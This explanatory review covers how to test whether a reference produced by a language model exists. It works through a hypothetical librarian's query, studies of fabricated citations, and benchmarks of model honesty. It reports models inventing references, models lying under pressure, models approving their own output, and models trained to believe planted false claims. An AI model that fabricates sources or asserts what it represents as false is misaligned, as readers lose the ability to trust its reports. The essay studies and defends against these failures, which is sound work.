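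Agrawal and colleagues list the indirect scores of 30 randomly chosen titles of each kind for two models. Sorted by score, they show how much a single result is worth:

| Overlap between author lists | GPT-4, real titles | GPT-4, invented titles | ChatGPT, real titles | ChatGPT, invented titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 26 | 8 | 23 |
| Below 0.5 | 7 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.5 or more | 21 | 3 | 17 | 1 |

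A score of at least 0.5 multiplies the odds that a GPT-4 title is real by 7 (21/3). For ChatGPT the factor is 17, but that estimate is very rough because it rests on one invented title. A score of zero multiplies the odds that a GPT-4 title is invented by 13. For ChatGPT the factor is only about three, because ChatGPT often couldn't say who wrote real works either.

### When an invented book has an obvious author

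GPT-4 invented a book called "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making". In all three sessions it said the authors were Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real textbook called "Introduction to Operations Research". For another invented title, which began with "Exploratory Data Analysis", the model named John Tukey in two of three sessions. Tukey wrote the classic book of that name. The only GPT-4 invention in the table with a perfect score was a book on "the 4EM Approach", a method for modelling businesses. A real book on 4EM has a similar title.

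In these cases the title led the model to the same likely name each time. So agreement on a famous author is weaker evidence than agreement on an obscure one. The librarian could open new sessions and ask who wrote "Fog and the Keeper's Log", leaving the name out of her question. If the model answered H. Lindqvist every time, that would be hard to explain as a guess, because no Lindqvist has written on the subject.

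### Storing a title and knowing of a work

Runs can agree on a title but disagree on its author, because a request like the librarian's contains much of the title's wording but no surname. If the model gives the title with probability 0.95 and then names one of ten maritime historians with equal probability, two runs will agree on the title about 90% of the time, and when they do, they will agree on its author 10% of the time.

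When *Where Fake Citations Are Made* asked nine models for fifteen references at a time, 11% to 40% of the titles were right, depending on the model, but only 3% to 13% of the author lists. The study also trained probes to detect errors from the internal states of a Qwen model. Each probe had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.92 on the field it was trained on, but the probes were close to chance on other fields, at 0.46 to 0.59. The study concludes that the model represents errors in different fields separately. The probes might have failed to transfer simply because names and titles are such different kinds of text, but the result doesn't support the idea that one internal signal marks a whole reference as invented.

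A model has stored a title if it can reproduce the words. Here, it knows of a work if it also connects the title with details that can't be guessed from the title, and gives the same details in separate sessions. Repeating the title is evidence only of storage, and even then it isn't conclusive. ChatGPT produced the title of a real book, "Advanced Logic Synthesis", but its author lists for that book scored zero. It may have stored the title without the authors, or it may have combined two common phrases that happened to match a real title.

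### Inventions that come with authors

Some fabricated references appear in published papers complete with authors. Hundreds of papers credit "The art of writing a scientific article" to J. Van der Geer and the same two co-authors, so a model that had learned this reference would name them in every session. "Education governance and datafication" might also get the same names each time, even without such citations, because Williamson and Piattoeva are the obvious people to have written it.

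Questions about content should be harder to answer consistently. A well-known real work has reviews, summaries and arguments about its findings, but a phantom appears in little except reference entries and the sentences that cite it. Most of the papers Harzing read cited the Van der Geer article for statements on unrelated subjects, so a model has no consistent account of its findings to learn.

A model can learn false content too, though, if it is trained on enough text about it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents about each of 24 false claims, one claim at a time. One claim was that cakes usually bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The trained model applied it to questions that didn't mention it, such as what safety rules a commercial bakery needs. A model that had learned a false claim this way would give matching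 wrong answers to indirect questions about it. No known phantom article has close to 40,000 documents describing it.

A model may even learn a false claim that it made up itself and that appears in no document. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, studied reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a question several times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Success depends only on the final answer, so training also reinforces any false statements in the reasoning of a successful attempt. In their illustration, a model suggests that Mount Everest is in Arizona, drops the idea and still answers the question correctly.

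Atmakuru and Goyal turned such statements into multiple-choice questions and followed six models through training. The models' recall of reinforced falsehoods rose by 4.83 percentage points on average, compared with 0.17 for falsehoods they had produced on questions outside the training set. The models retained falsehoods they had retracted almost as well as the others. They also became less likely to decline to answer, which matters for the author test because it counts a refusal as no overlap.

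An increase of five points wouldn't make a model repeat an author list in every session, and choosing a falsehood from four options is easier than recalling it unprompted. But training covered the roughly 3,600 questions only once, so longer training could have a larger effect. If it did, a model might give an invented book the same authors every time, and nobody would find the reason by searching its training documents.

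### The test on newer models

Newer models still can't say who wrote many recent papers. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) gave three models the titles and years of 150 real papers from 2024 and 2025 and asked for the authors and the venue. A paper counted as recalled if the surnames overlapped by at least half. GPT-5.1 recalled none, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled 10% and Claude Opus 4.7 recalled 29%. The test measures whether answers are correct, not whether they match each other, and some of the papers appeared after GPT-5.1's training data ended. Even so, a low indirect score is weak evidence about whether a recent paper exists.

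Asked directly about the same papers, GPT-5.1 called 92% of them fake, while Opus called only 13% fake. Opus accepted 84% of the papers whose authors it couldn't recall, compared with 91% of those whose authors it could. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger take this as evidence that Opus is well calibrated and isn't relying on memory. It could also mean that Opus accepts unfamiliar titles by default. To tell which explanation is right, one would need to know how often Opus accepts invented papers that are equally recent and plausible.

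Titles are also more reliable than they were in 2023, so repetition adds less evidence that a reference is real. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) asked GPT-5.5 for 20 references related to each of 1,000 papers, once at low reasoning effort and once at high, without web search. They verified 78% of the references at low effort and 85% at high. About 7,300 references appeared in both lists. The published figures imply that roughly 89% of these were verifiable, compared with 72% of the low-effort references that didn't reappear. The odds of being verifiable were about three times as high for repeated references, compared with twenty times in Naser's audit of older models. The two studies used different prompts and matching rules, so only the direction of the difference deserves much confidence.

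GPT-5.5 also produced summaries of its reasoning, and at high effort these more often mentioned checking whether a reference existed. But within each effort level, lists whose summaries mentioned more checking weren't consistently more accurate. A model's report that it has checked a reference is therefore poor evidence that the reference is real.

### Models as judges of references

Xu and colleagues asked 13 models directly whether references from published papers were valid. Each model judged 50 valid and 50 invalid references, one at a time, with web search and step-by-step reasoning switched on. On average, the models judged 38% correctly, which is worse than chance. Only Baidu's ERNIE did better than chance, at 56%, and it did so by rejecting nearly everything, including 44 of the 50 valid references.

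A result below 50% needs explaining, because random guessing should get about half right. If every reply was a clear verdict, the models accepted 54% of the invalid entries and only 30% of the valid ones. Web search may be partly responsible, because the invalid entries came from published papers and a search can find the paper that cites them. The valid entries may also have been unusually obscure, if Xu and colleagues drew them from those their software had failed to match.

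Two of the same models did much better in *HALLMARK*, which gave them no search tools:

| Model | Valid entries accepted, Xu and colleagues | Invalid entries caught, Xu and colleagues | Valid entries accepted, *HALLMARK* | Invalid entries caught, *HALLMARK* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 24% | 95% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 38% | 32% | 85% | 61% |

The models were the same, so most of the difference must come from the entries and the set-up. *HALLMARK*'s valid entries came mainly from major machine-learning conferences, which models recall well, and most of its invalid ones were real references with altered details. Opus 4.7 caught 91% of the invalid entries and wrongly rejected 15% of the valid ones. Nearly all the models did worst on entries that had another paper's authors or a word or two changed in the title. Rewording the prompt also shifted a model's false-alarm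 rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, so a yes or no to the direct question depends partly on how the question is worded.

A model can agree with itself by repeating a title it produced or by later confirming that the title exists. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* measured the second kind of agreement in ten models, across 491 concepts. In each test, a model produces something with a required property and then judges whether its product has that property. For example, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, and then answers the new question.

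This kind of consistency went with more medical mistakes. On a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, a rise of 0.1 went with about 12% higher odds of reproducing a mistake that doctors had confirmed. The comparison covers only ten models, and, as acknowledged in the study, a general tendency to say yes can pass for consistency. The link also weakened substantially without one test, which checks whether a model will produce an answer with incomplete reasoning and then approve it. The finding may therefore reflect leniency more than consistency. Either way, a model that readily approves its own work will also tend to confirm the references it invents.

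### Truthful, mistaken or lying

Suppose two models each return "Fog and the Keeper's Log" in all five runs. One learned the title from papers that cite it and treats the article as real in its other answers. The other internally represents the article as fictitious but recommends it anyway because of hidden instructions. The librarian sees the same five answers from both, although the first model is mistaken and the second is lying. Further runs won't help distinguish them, because a model that always asserts what it represents as false will also answer consistently.

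In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) look for lies by asking a model about the same fact with and without a reason to lie. They define lying as saying something that differs from what one believes, with the intent that someone else believe it. To find out what a model believes, they ask it a neutral question three times. For yes-or-no claims, they add two questions about related details. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief on the matter and don't count any of its statements about it as lies. Then they put the model in a situation that favours a false answer, such as writing a press statement for someone with something to hide, and compare what it says with the belief they recorded.

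Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on 1,500 such cases. Among the ten whose lying rates they list, the range was 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Those models are now old, but the study also found that, across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were less honest (−0.60), so a model's record of getting facts right is a poor guide to whether it will state them under pressure.

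The same comparison could apply to references. A prompt that forbids an empty list, like the one Xu and colleagues used, pressures a model to produce titles, and a neutral question about one of those titles removes that pressure. If the model consistently denied that the title existed, its original answer would not match its belief. To be a lie, the answer would also need an intent to mislead, which Ren and colleagues build into their scenarios but don't test separately.

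Agrawal and colleagues say that a model can in a sense "know" when it is hallucinating a reference. Their direct questions support this better than their indirect ones, because a model that answers "no" in a new session has produced a judgment about the title. Conflicting author lists are visible only to someone who compares the sessions, so the model can't have ignored the conflict when it wrote the title.

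### Is a stable answer a belief?

Distinguishing a model's lies from its mistakes requires some criterion for what it believes. Ren and colleagues use stable answers, because a belief should guide a model's answers to different questions. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France should name Paris when asked for the capital, and should also send a traveller there who asks for directions to the capital. They report that larger models give consistent answers more often, as one would expect if the answers came from an increasingly coherent picture of the world. They also removed the pressure after GPT-4o had answered and asked whether its answer had been true. Its replies matched their labels in 84% of cases.

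However, repeating a question is a weak test on its own. A model that gives one answer to a yes-or-no question 80% of the time will give three matching answers 52% of the time. If the two related questions are equally uncertain, all five answers will match 33% of the time. Much of the test's strength therefore comes from the related questions, for the same reason that asking for authors is more informative than asking for the title again.

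Even related questions can fail to show whether a model believes a claim. Slocum and colleagues compared a model trained on a false claim with one given the claim in its instructions. The instructed model used the claim even in related tasks and estimates, so it would pass tests of repetition and many indirect questions. But it often gave up the claim when another model argued against it, and its internal states differed from those for true statements. The trained model usually defended the claim, and its internal states looked much more like those for genuine knowledge. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested a method in between, which trains a model to accept facts supplied in its prompt. The resulting beliefs were firmer than those from instructions alone but weaker when challenged than those from training on documents.

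When a model gives way in an argument, it may be only because it tends to agree with whoever it is talking to. The internal evidence helps because it doesn't depend on how the model handles an argument. Sometimes a model's behaviour is also inconsistent. Slocum and colleagues trained one model to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when they asked it to find errors in a text. Its answers were stable within each kind of task but contradictory between them, so whether it believed the law has no simple answer.

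The MASK procedure also depends on the model answering the neutral questions sincerely. It can catch a model that lies only when it has a reason to. But if a model gives the same false answer with and without pressure, and its answers to the related questions are consistent with that answer, the benchmark will record the falsehood as the model's belief and score the model as honest.

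## How to test a reference that several samples agree on

Samples may agree on a reference because the model learned about a real work (shared knowledge) or because it tends to generate a title nobody wrote (shared invention). The tests below run from least to most laborious. Someone who only wants to know whether an article exists can go straight to the search for the document, since the other tests mainly help explain the agreement.

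### Record which fields agree

A librarian can list the title, authors, journal, year, volume, pages and identifier from each run and count the matches in each field. If the model has memorized a real reference, some matches should be on details that nobody could guess from the topic, such as page numbers. If the reference is invented, the runs should agree mainly on likely choices, such as a prominent surname or a leading journal.

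*CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for software that checks references, also works field by field. It has separate categories for wrong journals, wrong years, false identifiers, and errors in several fields at once. It allows a normal gap in years between a preprint and its published version, and the librarian should too.

Page numbers often vary between samples even when the article is real, because models reproduce them unreliably. A matching identifier doesn't prove that a reference is real. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, found 13 fabricated references in 50 survey papers on language models, and two of them had the correct identifier of a real preprint. One of those two had an altered title, a conference where the preprint didn't appear and two extra co-authors. Those co-authors are also named in another reference, to a paper that can't be found.

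### Ask from another direction

The librarian can reword her question or ask what the journal has published about weather at sea. The model should return the reference again if it is a real article the model has learned well, but not if it built the title from her original wording. In an extreme case of such building, Xu and colleagues asked Grok 4 Fast for references in artificial intelligence, and it fabricated all of them, mostly by combining parts of the sample papers in the prompt.

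A little-known real article may also disappear, because the new question may lead the model to name better-known works instead. The librarian can check for this by making the same change of wording for an equally obscure article that she knows is real. If that article disappears as often, she has learned little about the fog article. She could also mistake an invented title for a real one if it is a distortion of a famous work, since both questions may lead the model to the same distortion.

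### Ask for details in separate runs

The librarian can open new sessions, give only the title, and ask who wrote the article, as Agrawal and colleagues did, or which lighthouses supplied the logbooks. The answers should match across sessions if the model knows the article and conflict if it invented it.

As with famous authors, an obvious answer proves little. Bell Rock is one of Britain's best-known lighthouses, so two sessions could easily name it without knowing of any article. Conflicting answers are also weak evidence that a recent or obscure work doesn't exist. The librarian should count refusals separately.

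### Ask a model from another developer

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* points out that running one model three times costs about as much as running three models once each. Using three models is better for exposing a fabricated reference that only one of them tends to produce. The librarian should ask the second model her original question, not whether the fog article exists, because asking about the article would give the model its title.

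If the article is real and reasonably well known, other capable models should sometimes produce it, while most fabricated references should come from only one model. But two models may have learned the same nonexistent reference, or may complete the same stock phrase in the same way, and only one model may have memorized an obscure real article.

### Compare answers with and without web search

A real article should ideally appear both with and without search, and the search should lead to the article itself. A fabricated title should either disappear when search is on or lead only to pages that cite it. Those pages can mislead a model, as they did when Tay asked ChatGPT about "Education governance and datafication". A real article that exists only in print may also disappear when search is on, because the model then tends to cite works it can find online.

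Some academic search tools make this test more informative. Tay describes a design that gives each retrieved passage a unique code. The model writes only the code, so it can't invent a title, and ordinary software checks the code and inserts the stored reference. If the fog article appears in such a tool, the database must have a record of it, which the librarian can examine.

### Look for the document, not for mentions of it

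Crossref is a registry where publishers record their works and the permanent identifiers (DOIs) they assign to them. It differs from OpenAlex and Google Scholar in what it does with a reference that matches nothing:

| Service | What happens to an unmatched reference | What a record of the work shows |
|---|---|---|
| Crossref | Crossref keeps it and tries to match it again later | A publisher registered the work |
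| OpenAlex | OpenAlex drops it from the citing paper's list | A source that OpenAlex collects from has a record or copy of the work |
| Google Scholar | Google Scholar often creates a stub | If marked "[CITATION]", only that other documents cite the work |

Crossref's *Cited by participation* explains that some references will never match, either because the cited work has no DOI or because another agency registered its DOI. If a publisher supplies a DOI with a reference, Crossref assumes the DOI is correct.

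OpenAlex's *Citations* confirms that the index ignores references to unknown works. But an OpenAlex record doesn't guarantee that a publisher registered anything. According to *Works Overview*, a hosted copy that matches no existing work becomes a new work if it has a usable title. The librarian should open the copy to see what it is.

Google Scholar's *Search Help* explains that unticking "include citations" hides stubs. The 2008 version, Google Scholar's *Help*, said they were shown because much scholarly literature was still offline. Google Scholar still shows stubs, but the current page no longer gives that reason.

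### What a missing record is worth

Many real works are hard to match. Guenci, Heibi and colleagues (2025), in *A pipeline for matching bibliographic references with incomplete metadata*, report that about 39% of Crossref's 1.8 billion references specify no DOI, so the lack of one is hardly suspicious. A DOI that doesn't work is more suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the reference is fabricated, because some publishers display unregistered strings that look like DOIs (Crossref, *How do I spot a fake "DOI"?*, 2025).

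Matching software also makes mistakes. Crossref's *Reference matching for real this time* reports an older test in which the best version of a new method found 94.6% of the correct matches, and 98.1% of the matches it made were right. Crossref's *Improving our reference matching strategy to reduce incorrect citation links* describes a more recent finding of about 150,000 incorrect links to works published by Springer Nature, three-quarters of which came from Crossref's own matching. The references gave "1" as the first page of articles that have no page numbers, and the software did not detect the inconsistency. These links are a tiny fraction of the nearly two billion in the database, but they show how a registry can attach a faulty reference to the wrong real work.

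İlter's audit shows how much the starting rate of fabrication matters. Its first version reported that 17% of the citations were phantoms, mainly because the software had damaged references while reading them from PDF files. The corrected version found 13 fabrications among the 9,012 references that could be checked, or 0.14%. The first automated pass had flagged 49 references as not found or as having another work's identifier. A fabricated reference was about 79 times as likely as any other to be flagged (5/13 against 44/8,999), but fabrications were so rare that 90% of the flagged references were not fabricated.

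In the librarian's case, fabrications are common to begin with, so she can conclude much more from a missing record. If she started at even odds and the factor of 79 applied, she would be 99% sure the article didn't exist. Nearly all recent papers on language models are online, but older geography articles are less likely to be, so the factor is probably smaller for her.

The other eight fabrications partly matched real titles, so an approximate match needs a closer look. An automated comparison of authors flagged only two of the nine references that İlter calls chimeric because they recombine parts of real publications. İlter found the other seven by reading the entries.

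The best check is usually to look in the journal itself. Research Information's *The fake citation landscape* recommends opening the journal's page for the exact volume and issue, and warns about translations and journals that are hard to access. Xu and colleagues searched all of the 2021 proceedings of an operating systems conference to confirm that a supposed paper, "Heimdallr", wasn't there. But a translated title can make a real paper look fabricated. Xu and colleagues' list of repeated invalid references includes "Reduction of a game with complete memory to a matrix game", which seven papers cite. Game theorists know this as the English title of a 1962 paper by the Soviet mathematician I. V. Romanovskii.

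### Find the earliest appearance

If the librarian can't find the document, she can look for the first paper that cites it. Tay notes that the commercial citation indexes Web of Science and Scopus let users search references that match no indexed work. The librarian can sort the results by date, compare the wording and check whether the citing papers share authors or cite one another.

Citations of a real article should begin soon after publication and vary only by ordinary slips, whereas the first trace of an invented one is a mention, perhaps many years after its supposed publication date. The form of an error can also show where it came from. Sakai and colleagues found a conference paper that cites "A systematic evaluation of large language models for natural", a title that stops mid-phrase. The Semantic Scholar record for the real work stops at the same word, so the error probably came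 from there.

The earliest mention she can find may not be the first, and unreliable journals may give false dates. Old errors also remain in indexes. Google Scholar says updating an existing record usually takes six to nine months, and sometimes over a year.

### What carries over from citation studies

The stability score of Xu and colleagues equals one minus Simkin and Roychowdhury's ratio D/T, if D counts distinct titles instead of distinct misprints. The same measure therefore applies to both copied misprints and repeated inventions. The misprinted citations of Kosterlitz and Thouless have a stability of 0.77 (1 − 45/196), close to the 0.8 (1 − 1/5) of the librarian's five identical answers.

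Two rules from that research also apply to language models. A shared error is better evidence of a common source if two sources are unlikely to make it independently, so two models that give the same wrong page numbers have probably learned from the same text or used the same database. And reports with a common source count as one piece of evidence, however many there are.

Simkin and Roychowdhury's interpretation of D/T doesn't apply to independent samples. In their model, each citation can be copied from an earlier one, so the order of the citations matters and an early misprint has more chances to be copied. The librarian's fifth run has no access to her first four, so the order of her runs carries no information, and appearing early doesn't make a title more likely to appear again.

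The ratio also behaves differently as the count grows. In the copying model, D and T both eventually grow in proportion to the number of citations, N. If R is the chance that someone consults the original and M is the chance of a new misprint, D/T settles at

R + M − RM

which is close to R because M is small. With samples, new titles become rarer as the familiar ones recur. If title i has probability pᵢ, the expected number of distinct titles after n samples is

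D = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

This grows more slowly than n, so D/T falls towards zero. The table compares a copying model, with R = 0.2 and M = 0.01, and a language model that chooses among 50 equally likely titles:

| Citations or samples | D/T for copied misprints | D/T for repeated samples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| No limit | 0.21 | 0 |

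D/T can't measure how much a model has "read". GPT-5's fabricated references had a stability of 0.040, which makes D/T 0.96. Under Simkin and Roychowdhury's interpretation, this would mean that GPT-5 consulted the original works 96% of the time, but those works don't exist.

The collision probability is better for comparing experiments of different sizes. For the model with 50 equally likely titles, it is 0.02 no matter how many samples someone draws.

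### A hypothetical article, test by test

Every result and probability in this example is hypothetical. The librarian wants to know whether an article called "Fog and the Keeper's Log" exists, even if the model has some of its details wrong. She assumes that 40% of the titles the model gives on subjects like hers are real, so her starting odds are 0.67 to 1.

For each test, the person checking the reference estimates how likely the result would be if the article existed and if it didn't, then multiplies the odds that it exists by the ratio of the first estimate to the second.

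| Result | Chance if it exists | Chance if it doesn't | Odds multiplied by | Probability that it exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer gives the title | | | | 40% |
| Four more runs repeat it | 80% | 14% | 5.7 | 79% |
| It mostly disappears when she rewords the question | 30% | 75% | 0.40 | 60% |
| Separate sessions name different authors | 50% | 90% | 0.56 | 46% |
| Another developer's model never gives it | 80% | 95% | 0.84 | 42% |
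| Crossref has no record of it | 10% | 99% | 0.10 | 7% |
| The journal's 2009 volume doesn't contain it | 50% | 100% | 0.50 | 3% |
| Three papers cite it, none before 2024 | 3% | 10% | 0.30 | 1% |

The repeated runs count only once, because they all come from one model. Their agreement on the journal and the year doesn't count as further evidence, because those details come from the same answers and are easy to guess.

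She has to estimate each later chance given the earlier results. Taken alone, conflicting authors might have only a 30% chance if the article existed. But if a real title disappears when she rewords the question, the model probably learned the work only weakly and would often get its authors wrong too, so she uses 50%. She also uses 50% for the journal check, for a similar reason. If the article is real but the model named the wrong journal, her Crossref search may have missed it because she included the journal's name, and the 2009 volume won't contain it either.

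With search on, the model's answer is that the article exists, with links to two of the three citing papers. Google Scholar has a stub with three citations. She counts the links, the stub and the papers as one piece of evidence, because the links and the stub both come from the papers. She traces the papers before revising her view of whether the article exists. The timing of the three citations makes them less encouraging, because a real article from 2009 would seldom go uncited for fifteen years and then attract three.

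She would get a very different result if she counted dependent evidence repeatedly. If she multiplied by 5.7 for each of the four repeats, and by 6 for the stub and each of the three papers without checking their dates, the odds that the article exists would be nearly 9,000 to 1, even after she included all the unfavourable results from the other tests.

Her final 1% depends heavily on the Crossref and journal checks, without which it would be 18%. If the journal had never registered its older articles, the missing Crossref record would mean almost nothing. The journal's own volume would then be much stronger evidence than the table suggests, because the failed search would no longer suggest that the reference names the wrong journal.

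### An experiment with planted references

These tests can show that a reference is false, but not whether a model memorised or invented it. To tell the two apart, researchers could plant 600 false references in the training text of small models. Half would have titles made of a field's stock phrases, and half would have unlikely titles. Each reference would also have an unusual surname and a random first page between 1 and 1,000.

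The researchers would then randomly assign each reference to appear 0, 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 times in the reference lists of otherwise ordinary papers. Niimi's curve for GPT-4.1 passes its midpoint at 90 citations, well within this range. They would train at least six models and change the assignments each time, so that every reference was absent from the training text of at least one model.

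The researchers would turn search off, ask each model about the relevant topics, and count how often each false title appeared. The rate in models that had never seen the title would measure reinvention, and any increase above that rate in the other models would measure the effect of planting. If a title appeared in 4% of samples without planting and 30% with 100 planted copies, planting would account for 26 percentage points. The randomly chosen first page number provides a second check, because a model that reinvents a title should match it only about once in a thousand times.

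A thousand samples from one model show only what that model tends to produce, so the researchers should count each combination of a reference and a model as one observation. They should also keep the planted text private. If they put it online, search engines could index the false references and other people might cite them.

Small models may memorise less than commercial ones, so a second part of the experiment could track phantom references already in circulation. For each one, the researchers would write several decoy titles on the same topic and keep them secret. They could publish a cryptographic hash of the list, a short code that would let them prove later that they hadn't changed it. They would then ask successive versions of commercial models for references on those topics, again with search off.

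A high rate for a phantom, which Tay suggested looking for, wouldn't show memorisation by itself, because an easily invented title may be why the phantom spread. The researchers should compare the gap between the rates for phantoms and decoys in models trained before and after each phantom began to circulate. If the gap widens, the models have probably learned the phantom from text. If the phantom and its decoys become more common together, a general change in how the models write references is a better explanation.
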